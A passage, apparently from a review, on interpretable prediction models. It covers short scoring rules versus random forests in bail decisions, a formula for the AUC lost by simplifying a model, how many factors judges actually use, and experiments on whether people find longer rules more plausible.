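These figures are estimates, not the results of an experiment. When a judge set bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released without it, so the researchers used a lasso model to predict the outcome wherever the rule and the judge disagreed. Judges may also have noticed things missing from the records, so the researchers tested how the estimates would change if a hidden trait doubled the odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. Such a trait typically moved the estimated share of missed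 court dates by half a percentage point, and one with threefold effects moved it by about one point. The true change in that share could be larger than 0.3 points, though still small next to the rise in releases.

The random forest and the short rule performed equally well, so the short rule loses almost nothing here, and its advantage over judges doesn't come from using few features. Part of the advantage comes from consistency, since some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%. A long model would also make decisions more consistent if judges followed it, but Jung and colleagues didn't test whether judges would follow either kind of model.

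On 22 public data sets, scores with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87. This was about the same as logistic regression with all the features, of which there were 38 on average, but below the random forest's 0.92. Jung and colleagues explain the small loss with a formula. They treat simplification as adding random noise to the full model's scores, and assume that both the noise and the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. The new AUC is then

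Φ(Φ⁻¹(original AUC) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class. If the original AUC is 0.90, it falls to 0.87 when γ is 0.25 and to 0.82 when γ is 1. The researchers call the AUC comparable for any γ up to 1, which is generous at the upper end.

### How many factors people weigh

Judges may already decide by something like a short rule. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, describes a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) in which a two-factor rule best fit 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in data from two British courts. People often believe they weigh more factors than this. US federal courts say they apply up to 13 factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but Beebe (2006) found that they appeared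 to use only two.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes the bail rule in these studies as a fast and frugal tree, which is not a linear model. Such a tree checks one factor at a time and can stop after any of them. In a linear score, a defendant's age can make up for a missed court date, but in the tree, later factors can't outweigh one that has already settled the decision.

Being able to predict someone's decisions from two factors doesn't show that the person can't use more. If the factors are correlated, a rule with two of them may fit well even when the person considered others. Someone who uses only a few factors may also use them poorly. In Jung and colleagues' data, young defendants who had missed four or more court dates were about as likely to be released as older ones who had missed only one.

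Studies of accuracy are more relevant to limiting the number of features. Early laboratory research found that people came closer to the best possible judgment when they had fewer than four items to combine, and that time pressure made them less accurate. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a study by Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020) in which military officers trained in simple rules were as accurate as those trained in more complex methods, so the simple rules saved effort but did not improve the decisions.

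*Determinants of linear judgment* analyses many studies that model people's predictions as weighted sums of cues, psychologists' term for features. Overall performance varied little between laboratory and field studies, although they differ in the number of cues. They also differ in how much the cues overlap, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number. Information about the task was the most effective feedback for people learning to make such predictions, which is another reason to suspect that training matters as well as the number of features.

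This research somewhat supports a limit of three or four features when people must combine them in their heads. It supports such a limit much less for a printed score, because the user can already see from the points how much each feature should count.

### Whether shorter models seem more convincing

People may be able to use a short model and still not find it convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates comprehensibility, measured by how few mistakes people make in applying a model, from plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. The paper's review of earlier studies found conflicting results. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. But the 100 students surveyed by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) rated larger models easier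 to understand for labor contracts, a familiar subject, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses, an unfamiliar one.

Experts can also find a model too simple. Kononenko (1993) reported that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which showed a weight for every attribute and sorted the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 2013 review by Freitas, which gives several reasons not to use size as the only measure of interpretability.

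In their own experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, one rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odor alone, while the other used four features of its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases. The table shows the correlation between rule length and people's preferences. A positive number means that people preferred longer rules.

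| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only cities and mushrooms had statistically significant correlations, both favoring longer rules, so people never showed a clear preference for shorter ones. Some people may have misread "and". A rule about films that are in English and from 2010 covers only films that are both, but in everyday speech "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. The researchers repeated the experiment with an entry quiz that screened out people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The mushroom result is based on only ten pairs, and 44% of recruits failed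 the quiz.

These were rules, not linear models. Each new condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases, whereas each new feature in a linear model adds to or subtracts from a total, so misreading "and" can't make a long list of weights more appealing. Kononenko's doctors provide the closest evidence, because the naive Bayes model they preferred adds up a contribution from each attribute, much as logistic regression does. But they were comparing it with a tree, so they may have liked the weights, or the sorting of evidence into for and against, rather than the larger number of attributes.

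Information about accuracy can also influence which model people accept. In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. People now preferred rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24), but the number of films a rule covered had no detectable effect on their preference. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer one for 53% of 55 films, a difference in success rate that could easily be due to chance.
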